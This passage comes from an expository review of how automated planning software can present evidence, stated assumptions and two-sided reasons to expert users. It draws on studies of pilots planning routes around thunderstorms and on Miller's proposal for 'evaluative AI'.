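The study by Palod and colleagues offers some support for giving reasons on both sides, but half the answers its participants judged were wrong, and most planners are right more often than that. Suppose 90 of 100 plans are good, and people accept good and bad plans at the same rates as the participants accepted right and wrong answers. With two-sided reasons instead of one-sided ones, they would accept about one fewer bad plan, but also about six fewer good ones. That may be worthwhile where a bad plan is dangerous. The calculation only illustrates the trade-off, because people would probably accept more plans from a reliable planner.

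Two-sided reasons may also work less well for experts than for lay people. When participants said they already knew the answer to a question, they correctly judged 80% of answers shown without reasons but only 61.5% of those shown with reasons on both sides. These figures probably come from few judgments, because the researchers had chosen questions that most participants couldn't solve. Still, they justify testing two-sided reasons on experts before relying on them.

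An expert also has to read and assess two arguments instead of one for every plan, good or bad. And if the model doesn't include the truck's weight, the planner can't mention it in its objections any more than in its explanations.

#### Stated limits

The evidence for disclosing the model's limitations is indirect. In the thunderstorm case, the pilots knew which limits the computer had applied, but the software didn't tell them it had treated the forecast as certain, which it could have done in one sentence. Smith and colleagues recommend that the software go further and either warn pilots when a route passes too close to a developing storm or not suggest that route.

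A general warning is unlikely to be enough. Every participant in the restaurant game knew that some suggestions might be bad, but those who saw no subgoals still followed more of the bad ones. They knew to be careful but not which suggestion to doubt. "This plan assumes that every truck can use every road" is more useful than "this plan may contain errors", because a driver can compare it with what he knows.

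One specific sentence takes seconds to read, but a full list of assumptions takes much longer, and people who see the same list with every plan will probably stop reading it. The software could show only the assumptions that matter most to the current plan, though it still couldn't include a limit that nobody has thought of.

#### Evidence on the expert's own idea

Miller, whose survey of social science introduced many of the criteria for explanations, has since proposed a different approach that he calls *evaluative AI*. The software gives a person evidence for and against each option she is considering, rather than recommending one and defending it. So she stays in control of the reasoning and isn't given a recommendation that she might accept too readily.

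This could work for the driver even though the model is wrong. He knows that he can't use the bridge, and the software shows him that the meat would spoil on the other road, so he can conclude that the truck can't do the job.

The pilots who could only draw their own routes had something similar. The computer worked out the consequences of their ideas but proposed none of its own. It also didn't collect arguments for and against their ideas. In another of the four cases, drawing a route leg by leg made pilots notice how close the most efficient path came to a storm. Six of the ten chose a route further away, and some remarked that the forecast might be wrong. Pilots who let the computer find the route often checked it only on a map of the whole country and decided it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable in that case, but asking what happens if the forecast is wrong would have helped with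 the storms in Texas.

This approach also had costs:

- Four of the ten pilots chose a detour in another case that used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in the group had not looked at the winds.
- In the thunderstorm case, two pilots made six attempts each at drawing a route, and one chose a detour that used 24% more fuel than the better western route.
- One pilot drew the dangerous route between the storms without any suggestion from the computer.

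This approach can even make matters worse in an emergency, as it did with Pritchett's aid, which only checked pilots' own plans. Hints during normal flight, like those Zhang and colleagues gave, let pilots do some of the thinking when there is less pressure.

Smith and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the computer finds the best route on each side of a storm and the pilot chooses between them. She would not have to draw routes, but she would still have to look at the weather to choose. They had not tested the idea, and warn that pilots might concentrate on the routes offered and fail to notice that all of them are poor.
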